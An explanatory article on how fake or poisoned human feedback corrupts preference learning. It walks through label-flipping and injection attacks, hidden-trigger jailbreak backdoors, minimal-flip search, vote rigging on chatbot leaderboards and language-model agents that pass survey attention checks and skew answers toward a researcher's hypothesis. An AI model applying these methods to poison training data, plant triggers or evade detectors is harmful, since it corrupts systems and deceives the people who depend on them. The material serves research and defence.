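# Learning human preferences when some of the human behaviour is fake

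## How machines learn preferences from behaviour, and what counts as fake

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses people's behaviour, such as the replies they choose, the films they rate and the links they click, to estimate what they want. Chatbots, recommendation systems and some robots depend on it because nobody can write down a complete rule for a good answer or a comfortable ride. The method needs records of human behaviour, which software can now forge.

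Suppose a company trains a chatbot on pairwise choices. Raters using seventy accounts see a question with two candidate replies and pick the better one, many thousands of times. Sixty-six of the accounts are each run by a person, and a program runs the other four. The program usually picks the reply an ordinary rater would, but when the question is about back pain, it picks the one that mentions a particular brand of painkiller. The company trains on all the choices, and the chatbot may then recommend that brand far more often than the sixty-six people would have liked. This example is invented, but its proportions come from a real dataset. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that one open collection of about 330,000 question-answer pairs came from only 70 annotators, so four malicious ones could corrupt nearly 6% of it.

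### From behaviour to a score

The company is trying to recover a reward function, a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes that people want more. Nobody can observe that function directly, so the learner estimates it with a preference model (called a "reward model" in much of the literature), a learned function that scores outcomes and so predicts which of them people prefer. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) split the work into two steps. The first fits the preference model to the user's feedback. The second uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, to train a system to produce outputs that the preference model scores highly. Chatbot developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Mistakes in the scores carry over into the finished system because the second step maximises those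 scores.

Machines can learn preferences from several kinds of behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) interpret each kind as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose options with higher reward. The set varies with the kind of behaviour. In a pairwise comparison, it contains the two items on the screen. In a demonstration, where a person performs the task, it contains every way the person could have performed it. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen stopping it over letting it carry on. Someone who clicks a link has chosen it over the others on the page, though the learner must infer which of the others the person noticed.

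Learning from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. It searches for reward functions under which the observed behaviour would have made sense, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well under it. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a rug and a goal. A person demonstrates a path that goes around the rug and ends at the goal. That path counts against every reward function that favours stepping on the rug or penalises reaching the goal, since the person could have stepped on the rug or avoided the goal. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal carries less information, because it can show whether the rug is good or bad but not the value of the goal.

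A rating gives a single item a score, such as four stars out of five. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training chatbots, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Raters sometimes express degrees of preference (those for early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie), but developers usually reduce the answer to a chosen reply and a rejected one. Each record can take substantial work. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes contractors for OpenAI who read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user is asking for, and then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's replies.

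The usual formula for turning comparisons into scores dates from 1952 and bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If outcome A has score r_A and outcome B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability P that a rater prefers A is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, P is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions. The gap can be calculated from an observed split with r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

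A real dataset rarely contains the same pair a hundred times, so the learner trains a neural network to compute a score from the text of a reply. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices, taken together, as probable as possible under the formula. A choice that the current scores make unlikely changes the network more than one they already predict. Because similar replies tend to get similar scores, each recorded choice also shifts the scores of replies that no rater saw.

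Jeon and colleagues use a more general version, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). β measures how reliably people pick the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the better option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

### The assumption about who is choosing

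All of these methods assume that the recorded behaviour came from the people whose preferences the learner is trying to learn. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which n annotators each have hidden utilities for the possible replies. Each choice reflects those utilities plus a random disturbance, and the learner fits one preference model to the pooled choices, giving every annotator a weight of 1/n. A program that holds four of seventy accounts therefore has 4/70 of the weight, and its "utilities" are whatever its operator typed in. The formula treats these accounts like any others, so the learner still produces a score for every reply.

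A learner can't reliably detect fake data by how badly they fit the formula, because genuine data fit it badly too. Lambert explains that people's preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, can be circular on complex matters, and have several dimensions that the formula combines into a single number.

### Four failures

Genuine behaviour expresses the judgement of the person the record attributes it to. Fake behaviour is data that passes for a person's behaviour but came from something else, or from a person acting for an attacker. Many cases fall between the two, and it helps to separate four ways a record can go wrong.

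A rater may read both replies about back pain carefully and still pick the one with the wrong dose, because the mistake is hard to spot. This is an honest error, so the behaviour is genuine. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites such mistakes as the reason for treating annotators as "noisily rational", meaning that they choose the better option only with some probability. The formula allows for mistakes that are independent and become rarer as the gap in quality widens. But if most raters miss the same wrong dose, the preference model will score that reply highly.

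*More than just noise*, an article on survey research, defines careless answering as a failure to read or adequately process the content of an item. The answers need not look random. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* gives the example of someone who repeatedly ticks 1-2-3-4-5 down the page. Careless answers are distinctive because the respondent isn't trying to create any particular impression. Under the definitions above, they are not fake, because a person produced them, but they are not genuine either, because they express no judgement.

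Some people delegate their answers to a chatbot. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories with their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid study participants. They counted a submission as affected when ChatGPT's output answered a question or materially contributed to the answer, whether or not the study allowed it. Only about 1% of submissions were affected, but 55% of those included a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. In 40% of the affected submissions, the worker had a single exchange with ChatGPT. One submission can therefore contain both genuine and fake answers, so it makes sense to apply the word "fake" to individual answers. One contractor, dismissed over the "authenticity" of the work, told the reporter in Cox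 (2026), *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, "I just needed a little boost". A delegated preference is fake by the definition above, even though no attacker is involved.

The remaining failure is deliberate fabrication, where someone produces behaviour in order to change what the system learns. People can do this without software. Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and described either choosing outputs at random or purposely choosing the worst one, in order to sabotage the training. The random choices are careless answers and the worst-output choices are fabricated ones, so labelling each person a "good rater" or "bad rater" would miss that the same person gave both kinds in the same job.

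### Why fabrication is not noise

*Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys* describes survey bots' answers as random noise, which inflates the error and pulls correlations towards zero. This description is right for a bot that clicks at random, but it is badly wrong for an attacker, whose influence can't be removed just by collecting more data.

People split 60 to 40 in favour of A on the earlier pair. If coin tosses replace 20 of the 100 choices, the expected count becomes 58 to 42. The score gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32, but A still leads. More coin tosses shrink the gap further without reversing it. If votes for B replace the same 20 choices instead, the count becomes 48 to 52, and B leads. A larger dataset averages out the coin tosses, but if the fake share (the fraction of the data that is fake, ε) stays at 20%, the number of fake votes for B grows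 in proportion to the dataset.

The errors in fabricated data are correlated, and an attacker also chooses where to put them. The painkiller program agrees with everyone else on thousands of questions and answers dishonestly on only a handful. If raters can choose or skip questions, its four accounts may supply much more than 6% of the choices about back pain. A tiny overall share can therefore matter, and 0.3% was enough in the most vulnerable setting that Wu and colleagues tried.

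Delegation falls between noise and attack. If many raters consult the same chatbot, they adopt the same habits of judgement, so their errors are probably correlated, as an attacker's would be. But nobody chose those errors for their effect, and there is no reason to expect them to cluster on the questions an attacker would target.

A data collector can also steer a preference model without any fake behaviour, by choosing which person judges which item. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies this method. Suppose Alice tends to find health replies unsafe and Bob tends to find political ones unsafe. Giving Alice the health reply and Bob the political one raises the number of "unsafe" verdicts, although both answer truthfully and do the same amount of work as before. The researchers simulated this with existing safety judgements from 104 people, three per person, using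 each person's past answers to plan the assignments. In one split of the data, the share of new replies that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from about 16% to 72%. In another it rose from 0 to 5%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the items. A detector of fake behaviour would find nothing, because every answer is genuine even though the data can be unrepresentative.

### The attacker's goals, knowledge and budget

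Security researchers call it poisoning when an attacker adds or alters training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. The danger depends on the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts the goals of attacks on machine learning into breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity and compromising privacy. Someone who only submits fake choices is hardly attacking privacy. An attack on availability would make the whole preference model useless, which is roughly what the contractor who picked the worst outputs was attempting. An attack on integrity changes part of the model and leaves most of it intact. Wu and colleagues divide integrity attacks into promotion, which raises the scores of chosen targets, and demotion, which lowers them. A seller might promote its own product or demote a competitor's, and someone else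 might want a chatbot to stop giving out information about vaccines. These narrower attacks are harder to detect. Wu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it barely lowers the model's overall accuracy on test data, and they add that people disagree so much about preferences that even a drop of more than 10% need not discredit the data.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows it fully, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and most real cases fall somewhere in between, which NIST calls "gray-box". Knowledge of the defences matters as much as knowledge of the model. Defenders should plan for an adaptive attacker, who changes the fakes in response to the detector or the learning method. The people who police contractors' work seem to agree. Cox quotes an internal document that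 forbids reviewers to tell workers why they suspect AI use, on the grounds that workers hide it more easily once they know what reviewers look for.

Wu and colleagues express the attacker's budget as a cap B on the number of choices the attacker can flip, so at most B/n of a dataset of n choices can be fake. The cap stands for practical limits on how many accounts one person can open, how many devices their malware can reach, and how many hired raters they can bribe. In this model, the attacker can reverse a rater's answer but cannot write the replies the rater sees or add new comparisons. NIST's broader definition of data poisoning also covers inserting new examples, which is closer to what a program with its own accounts can do.

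### Three lines of defence

The defender can start by screening the data. A detector, a classifier that estimates whether a piece of behaviour is genuine or fake, marks suspicious choices, and the company drops them before training. But there are no correct answers to check preferences against. Wu and colleagues observe that even a manual check cannot reliably identify poisoned choices, because a strange choice may come from someone with strange tastes.

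Some fakes will get through, so the next defence is to learn in a way that tolerates them, by limiting how far any small group of records can move the scores. The company can do this simply by changing how it collects data. Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators, giving each a small portion of the work, and settling every question by a majority vote over several answers. An attacker with four of seventy accounts would then seldom decide the result, unless the attacker could get all four to answer the same question.

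Finally, the defender can verify the source, using evidence other than the behaviour itself to establish that a person produced it. Doing this for every choice would be expensive, so a company might instead build a trusted set, a small body of data that it has independently verified as human, and use it to check the rest. Sign-up checks alone aren't enough. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found social media groups where people try to buy and sell accounts for AI-training work, so the person answering may not be the one who passed the checks.

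## How a small share of fake behaviour changes what is learned

How well these defences must work depends on how many missed fakes it takes to change the result. The simplest way to estimate this is to treat the training data as a mixture. Each record comes from genuine behaviour with probability 1 − ε, and from a generator (the program or model that produces the fakes) with probability ε. If P is the distribution of genuine behaviour and F the distribution of fake behaviour, the learner sees draws from

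(1 − ε)P + εF

and fits its scores to the whole mixture. The attacker can choose F freely but would like ε to be small, since every fake costs effort and risks discovery.

### When the ranking flips

Suppose a fraction p of people prefer reply A to reply B, with p above one half, and every fake chooses B. A then receives a share (1 − ε)p of the recorded choices. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A the higher score only while that share is above one half, so the learned ranking flips once

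ε > 1 − 1/(2p)

If 60% of people prefer A to B, fake choices that all favour B must exceed 16.7% of the data to reverse the ranking. If 52% prefer A, 3.8% is enough. Close preferences are the easiest to reverse, while a unanimous one holds until fake choices outnumber real ones. The scores shift well before the ranking does. When 60% of people prefer A and 10% of the data is fake, A still leads by 54% to 46%, but the gap between the two scores falls from 0.41 to 0.16.

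The share of fake data an attacker needs also depends on what they can do to the data. Suppose 1,000 genuine choices split 600 for A and 400 for B. An attacker who can only add comparisons needs 200 votes for B to create a tie, which is again 16.7% of the resulting 1,200. An attacker who can flip existing labels needs to flip only 100, because each flip moves a vote from A to B. The required share of flipped labels is p − 1/2.

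| Share of people who prefer A | Fake share needed if the attacker adds votes | Share of labels needed if the attacker flips them |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 52% | 3.8% | 2% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 75% | 33.3% | 25% |
| 90% | 44.4% | 40% |

Flipping an existing answer has more effect per record than injecting a new one, but it requires access to other people's answers and only works on comparisons already in the dataset. An attacker who injects data may also be able to choose the questions, which can matter more than the difference in effect per record. If an attacker controls 1% of all choices and puts all of them into a topic that makes up 5% of the data, 20% of the choices in that topic are fake, which is enough to reverse a 60-40 split.

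Real data can contain very close contests. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. It ranks the chatbots by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two chatbots, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes the runner-up had lost to a much weaker chatbot, one in 43rd place and the other in 45th, and unlikely results like these affect the scores most.

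The two votes may well have been honest, and Huang and colleagues chose them with hindsight as the pair whose removal would most affect the ranking. But when they ran the same search on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader. The quality of the questions and the judges probably explains part of the difference.

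### Targeted damage and hidden triggers

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can get more of the desired effect, with less unintended damage, than one who flips them at random. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration. Its attack, RankPoison, aimed to make a chatbot write longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by length. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, favouring pairs in which the rejected reply was much longer than the chosen one and avoiding pairs where a flip would most harm the safety scores. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the altered data.

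The model poisoned with selectively flipped labels gave a longer answer than a cleanly trained one on 73.10% of the test prompts. When the researchers instead flipped the same number of labels at random, among pairs where raters had preferred the shorter reply, the figure was 57.09%. Random flipping was also easier to notice, because it raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while selective flipping raised it to 9.9%.

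Later work used the preference model's internal features to choose more precisely which comparisons to flip. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two small preference models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and identified 32 features associated with safe or unsafe content. When they flipped the small set of comparisons in which these features most strongly favoured the safe reply, the models' scores fell sharply on a safety test but barely changed on general chat. A developer who checked only chat quality would miss this attack, though any decent safety test would find it.

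A hidden trigger is harder to detect because the damage appears only when a prompt contains a particular word or topic. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who adds a secret word to some prompts and then marks the harmful reply as the better one. They poisoned an open dataset of harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic and trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On prompts containing the secret word, the preference model's accuracy at picking the safer reply fell from 75% to 44% with 0.5% of the data poisoned, and to about 30% with 4% poisoned. On prompts without the word, accuracy held up even with 10% poisoned.

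Corrupting the finished chatbot took about 5% of the data, ten times as much. In the reinforcement learning step, the chatbot writes its own replies and the preference model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose the text or label it directly. Rando and Tramèr found that smaller amounts were enough if training ran for longer or the attacker kept to a single harmful topic. A poisoned preference model does not automatically produce a poisoned chatbot, which matters when reading other figures in this field.

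These experiments covered only a few models, but *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested two types of attack in eight scenarios on 22 widely used models. The effect had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data, meaning that plotting one of the two on a logarithmic scale gives a straight line. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The planted behaviour also spread to triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data, so removing the original trigger phrase may not remove the problem.

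### Finding the fewest flips

The protection that Rando and Tramèr observed came from having two training steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has only one. It skips the separate preference model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. In effect, the chatbot supplies its own scores:

score of a reply = β × ln(its probability under the new model / its probability under the reference model)

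The reference model is a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this training, and β is a setting the developer chooses. DPO then fits the chatbot to the recorded choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, just as a developer would fit a preference model.

DPO can absorb a planted preference. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the PoisonBench training procedure and poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that an AI-related trigger would make the model volunteer a negative view of AI. Both models tested came to prefer the attacker's reply on nearly all the poisoned pairs, and the attack carried over to new prompts. Both still improved on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have had a reason to keep the poisoned data.

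An attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels has to choose which ones. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, found that this problem has a simple structure when the model is log-linear. In such a model, a fixed list of numbers, called features, describes each reply. The log-probability of a reply is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that training adjusts, plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given prompt.

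It does so by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the training error. Let d be the chosen reply's features minus the rejected reply's, and let q be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice. That comparison contributes

−(1 − q)βd

to the gradient. If someone flips the label, the contribution becomes

+qβd

The difference between the two is qβd + (1 − q)βd = βd. The probability q, which was the only part that depended on the model's weights, cancels out. For example, if the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 73%, the flip removes a pull of 0.27 in one direction and adds a pull of 0.73 in the other, for a total change of 1. At 95% the two pulls are 0.05 and 0.95, which also add up to 1.

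So an attacker can work out the effect of every possible flip before training begins. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular set of weights. With clean data, the gradient at that point is some vector g, which would move training away from it. Training will settle there only if the flips shift the gradient by exactly −g. The attacker therefore needs to find the smallest set of comparisons whose fixed shifts sum to −g, or come close enough.

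This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Yang and colleagues propose two approximate methods. One restates the search as a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and is practical only for small datasets. The other adds one flip at a time, always choosing the comparison that aligns best with the part of the target still missing.

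They tested both methods on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, seven of which had been flipped in a planted attack. Both methods found all seven flips and selected no other comparisons. The lattice method took about 0.7 seconds and the one-at-a-time method about 0.00014 seconds. They then retrained the model on the altered data and measured how far its reply probabilities had moved. The retrained model ended up 0.224 away from the cleanly trained model and only about 0.012 from the attacker's target.

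The researchers first picked seven flips and then defined the target as whatever those flips would produce, so they knew that a solution of that size existed. The experiment is good evidence that the search works, but it doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need to reach a goal chosen for its own sake, such as recommending a brand of painkiller. The attacker also needs to know the features, and large chatbots aren't log-linear. For other kinds of model, Yang and colleagues derive an exact formula for the shift, but it generally depends on the current weights, so the attacker can't do the whole calculation in advance. The simple version still holds for a separate preference model whose score is a weighted sum of features.

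### When no attack can succeed

The same geometry limits the attacker. Yang and colleagues assume that each reply's feature vector has length at most 1, so d has length at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If ‖g‖ is 10 and β is 0.1, that is at least 50. A target far from what the clean data support tends to have a large g and so to cost more.

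A sharper condition takes the directions of the flips into account. Let B be the length of the largest single shift, and let μ measure the greatest overlap in direction between any two shifts, from 0 (all perpendicular) to 1 (at least two lie along the same line). No set of K flips can hit the target exactly if

‖g‖² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

If μ is 0, 100 flips can move the gradient by at most 10B, because they push in unrelated directions. If μ is 1, the limit rises to 100B. A dataset of varied comparisons is therefore harder to steer than one full of near-duplicates. If the guarantee's condition fails, an attack may or may not exist.

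### How much data an attacker must add

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analysed attacks that add new comparisons to a clean dataset. They assume a powerful attacker who knows the whole learning set-up and can find a pair of replies with any desired difference in features. The attacks they construct repeat a single well-chosen comparison many times.

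For both RLHF and DPO, one can derive a number of added comparisons that is enough to bring the trained model close to the attacker's target. This number grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset, as the mixture model would suggest.

The figures proportional to the dataset's size are upper bounds on the number of comparisons an attacker needs, so a better attack might need fewer. The proof therefore doesn't show that the number needed must grow with the dataset, although Yang and colleagues cite it as showing this. DPO also has a lower bound, but its formula subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so the bound is uninformative when that dataset is large and the target is not far from the reference model. If the clean data already lead to the target, the attacker doesn't need to add any comparisons.

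Nika and colleagues also compare RLHF and DPO. They find that the further the target is from the reference model, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference, relative to RLHF. This result is for linear scores and log-linear models, and it complicates the claim that DPO must be the weaker method because it has one fewer step.

### Votes from ordinary users

An attacker may not need to be a hired rater, because some chatbot providers also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of ordinary users. These providers assume that millions of honest votes will outweigh a few bad ones. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in simulation in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker is a single user who can write prompts and vote but cannot edit the chatbot's replies or the training data. The attacker prompts the chatbot so that it sometimes produces a false statement, and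 votes for that statement when it appears.

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter open model and 2,000 training records, 10% of them poisoned. The training method was KTO, which learns from votes on single responses and doesn't need pairs. One attack tried to teach the model about a made-up animal called a "wag". In a two-option test, the model chose the false description 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had included the test question. When the researchers wrote the poisoned records straight into the training data, the model chose the false description 97% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

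In an experiment with fake financial news, 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. Adding more ordinary votes gave little protection, because the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes and much less on their share of the data.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that this happens because the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary votes are mostly about other things and push in unrelated directions. The result is consistent with the mixture model if the fake share is measured separately for each question. Hardly anybody else was voting on that headline, so the fake share on that question was close to 100%, however many votes arrived on other subjects. Genuine data dilute an attack only if they are about the same question. An attacker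 therefore needs few fake votes for two kinds of question: those that divide people almost evenly and those that hardly anyone else answers.

The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. An attack promoting an insecure coding habit still worked in 60% of open-ended tasks, but the wag and the fake news mostly failed to appear at moderate doses. Even when half of 10,000 records were poisoned, only 16% of the answers contained the planted content. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace facts it has learned. Under DPO, the wag attack reached only 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open-ended answers. The researchers call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but they seem much smaller than KTO's 51% and 65%.

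They also note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. There is therefore only weak evidence that one user could plant a new "fact" in a large commercial chatbot's everyday conversation, but stronger evidence that a user could shift a model between two habits it already has, such as writing secure code and writing insecure code.

### Rigged leaderboards

Fake votes can also distort public rankings of chatbots, which developers use to evaluate and design new models. Chatbot Arena hides the names of the two chatbots until the visitor has voted, to stop people voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found this protection weak. A simple classifier that counted the words in a reply could tell whether it came from a chosen chatbot, with over 95% accuracy for most of the chatbots tested.

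The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes only when the chosen chatbot seems to be one of the two on screen. Lifting the second-placed chatbot to first took 696 votes. Lifting the fifth-placed one to first took 3,127, or about 6.6% of the 47,703 votes it already had. The attacker had to ask about 206,000 questions in total, most of them while waiting for the right chatbot to appear.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can avoid most of that waiting. Bradley-Terry fits all the scores together, so a vote between any two chatbots can affect a third. If a close rival loses to another chatbot, the rival's score drops, and the attacker's favourite may overtake it without being in that vote.

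They simulated this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 chatbots. With 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1% of the total, the favourite rose about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on the favourite's own contests. Even when the favourite never appeared in the new contests, it rose five or six places. It typically started around 92nd, where a small change in score may move a chatbot several places, so a favourite near the top might not gain as much. In a smaller and more realistic simulation, with 25 chatbots whose names the attacker had to guess, the favourite rose three to five places on average.

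All of these attacks took place on copies of the voting data. In the first of the two studies, Chatbot Arena said that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard and that it was adding logins and CAPTCHA tests to its existing bot protection. This is mildly reassuring, but an operator can only report the attempts it notices. Min and colleagues had difficulty catching one of their own strategies with their detector of abnormal voting, even though they had not tried to disguise it.

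## Where fake behaviour comes from and how common it is

Most direct evidence of how often fakes occur comes from paid online surveys, which recruit through platforms that also supply people for AI research. Much of the argument about fakes in these surveys comes from treating proof that a program can pass for a person as proof that many programs do.

### What an autonomous respondent can do

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes surveys automatically. One part reads the web page and enters the answers, imitating a person's typing and mouse movements. The other part, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests), decides what to answer. For each survey, the model receives a description of an invented person, including age, race, education, income, home state and party. It keeps a record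 of its answers so that later ones are consistent with earlier ones. Its instructions are about 500 words long and contain no guidance on individual questions.

Survey designers catch careless people and crude bots with attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them should get right. Westwood gave the program 20 of these questions 300 times each, and it answered as a new invented person every time. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Designers also try to expose machines by asking for something few people can do, such as reciting the Constitution, and the program declined 97.7% of these requests. But it got about 75% of state capitals right, which is too many for ordinary Americans, and none of its invented people under 30 owned a home. An analyst might notice these patterns in a large batch of fakes, but would be unlikely to notice them in a single questionnaire.

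When Westwood added one instruction telling the program to favour Republicans, support for the Republican candidate in a 2028 presidential question rose from 38.3% to 97.3%. The party membership that the invented people reported hardly changed, so a pollster who checked only the sample's political make-up would have seen nothing wrong. Westwood then calculated how many such fakes would have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Each poll would have needed between 10 and 52, or at most about 3% of a typical sample. So few would have been enough because the race was close, as the flip threshold predicts. The calculation used published results, and nobody inserted fakes into a real poll.

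The program could also distort results without being told to. In a well-known type of experiment, people say whether they would support a US military strike, and the researcher varies whether the target is a democracy. The program correctly identified the researcher's hypothesis in over 84% of trials. Its invented people supported a strike on a non-democracy 57% of the time and on a democracy 23% of the time, a gap of 34 points. Among human respondents in an earlier study, the figures were 50% and 41%, a gap of 9 points. A program that answers in a rater's place might likewise favour the replies the developer appears to hope for, and the data would then seem to confirm what the developer already believed.

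This doesn't require an expensive model. Westwood put the cost of having a model complete a typical survey at about five cents, compared with a payment of perhaps $1.50. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) used a single computer to run three freely available models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 600 times on their own test survey. Most runs reached the end, and the models passed the attention checks embedded in the question pages every time.

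These models could not see pictures, but they answered the picture questions accurately by reading the page's underlying code, where file names and labels described each picture. When Panda and colleagues replaced the descriptions with meaningless ones, the models still finished the survey, but their accuracy on the picture questions fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. One small model that could see the page lost less accuracy.

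Picture descriptions exist partly for people who use screen readers, so removing them shuts out some genuine respondents. Removing them also works only when a question has a right answer to hide. Panda and colleagues left the test survey's other page unchanged; it asked questions with no correct answer, and preference data consist almost entirely of such questions.

### The dispute over how many there are

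Westwood's program answered surveys that Westwood had set up, and in most of the experiments the language model produced its answers directly, without going through the web page. The 99.8% therefore measures how well the model reasons about questions, not how well the whole program avoids detection on a real platform. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, compares the difference to that between taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault.

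Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make the same objection in more detail. They distinguish between people who consult a chatbot, programs that complete a survey once given the link, and programs that operate inside a panel, a company's standing pool of respondents. A program inside a panel would need an account with a believable history and would have to pass checks that compare devices and behaviour across many surveys. Westwood showed that a program can complete a survey from a link, but did not test whether one could last in a panel. Westwood concedes some of this in the original paper, noting that an attacker would have to create accounts and then get selected for the poll.

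Rothschild and colleagues also criticise a follow-up that Westwood published with Samuel Frederick in 2026, which audited one platform using typing speed and pasting. They object that it gave no questionnaire, sampling plan or analysis code. Without these, outsiders can't tell how much of the rate of chatbot use it reports comes from the method. They add that the audit shows no sign of using known methods of discouraging chatbot use, so its rate is probably higher than a careful researcher would see. They also complain that Westwood's first study withholds its code, but this is only partly right. An October 2025 draft offers the analysis code publicly and withholds only the scripts that submit answers to a survey site, to prevent misuse. However, an outsider would need those scripts to try the program on a real panel.

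Of the five critics, Andrew Gordon works for Prolific and David Rothschild used to advise it, and they disclose both ties. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the critics' reply in May 2026. Their distinction between kinds of program holds up regardless of these ties. But Prolific, as a recruitment platform, has an obvious interest in a low count of fakes, and that matters more when the critics do the counting themselves.

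Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They detected programs in at most 1% of responses on every platform except Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where the figure was 11–16%. The programs there looked more like old scripted bots than language models. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon said that the detection tool had caught all 125 chatbot-completed surveys in a trial and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But Prolific funded the study and built the tool, and Westwood, who had declined an invitation to take part, objected that outsiders cannot check it. The trial also covered only five chatbots and agents, so it doesn't show how well the tool would detect one built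 to evade it.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, university researchers Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave a survey to 211 people in person. They kept five tests that nearly all of these people passed and many AI agents failed, then ran the survey on seven online platforms.

| Source of respondents | Number of people | Failed at least one of the five tests |
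|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's 6% is not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate, so it is compatible with the 1% or less that Gordon and colleagues found. The figures in the middle of the table are harder to reconcile with that result. Some of the failures may come from people, since someone alone at home can paste in or look up an answer more easily than someone sitting with a research assistant.

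The count could also be too low. One agent, whose designer knew all five tests, went undetected, though the designer did not attempt one of them. Zhang and colleagues doubt that such agents are common, because this one cost $6.23 per survey and the survey paid $1. That loss would deter someone who wants to earn money, but not someone who wants to change a result. At that price, 52 fakes cost about $324, plus whatever the accounts cost.

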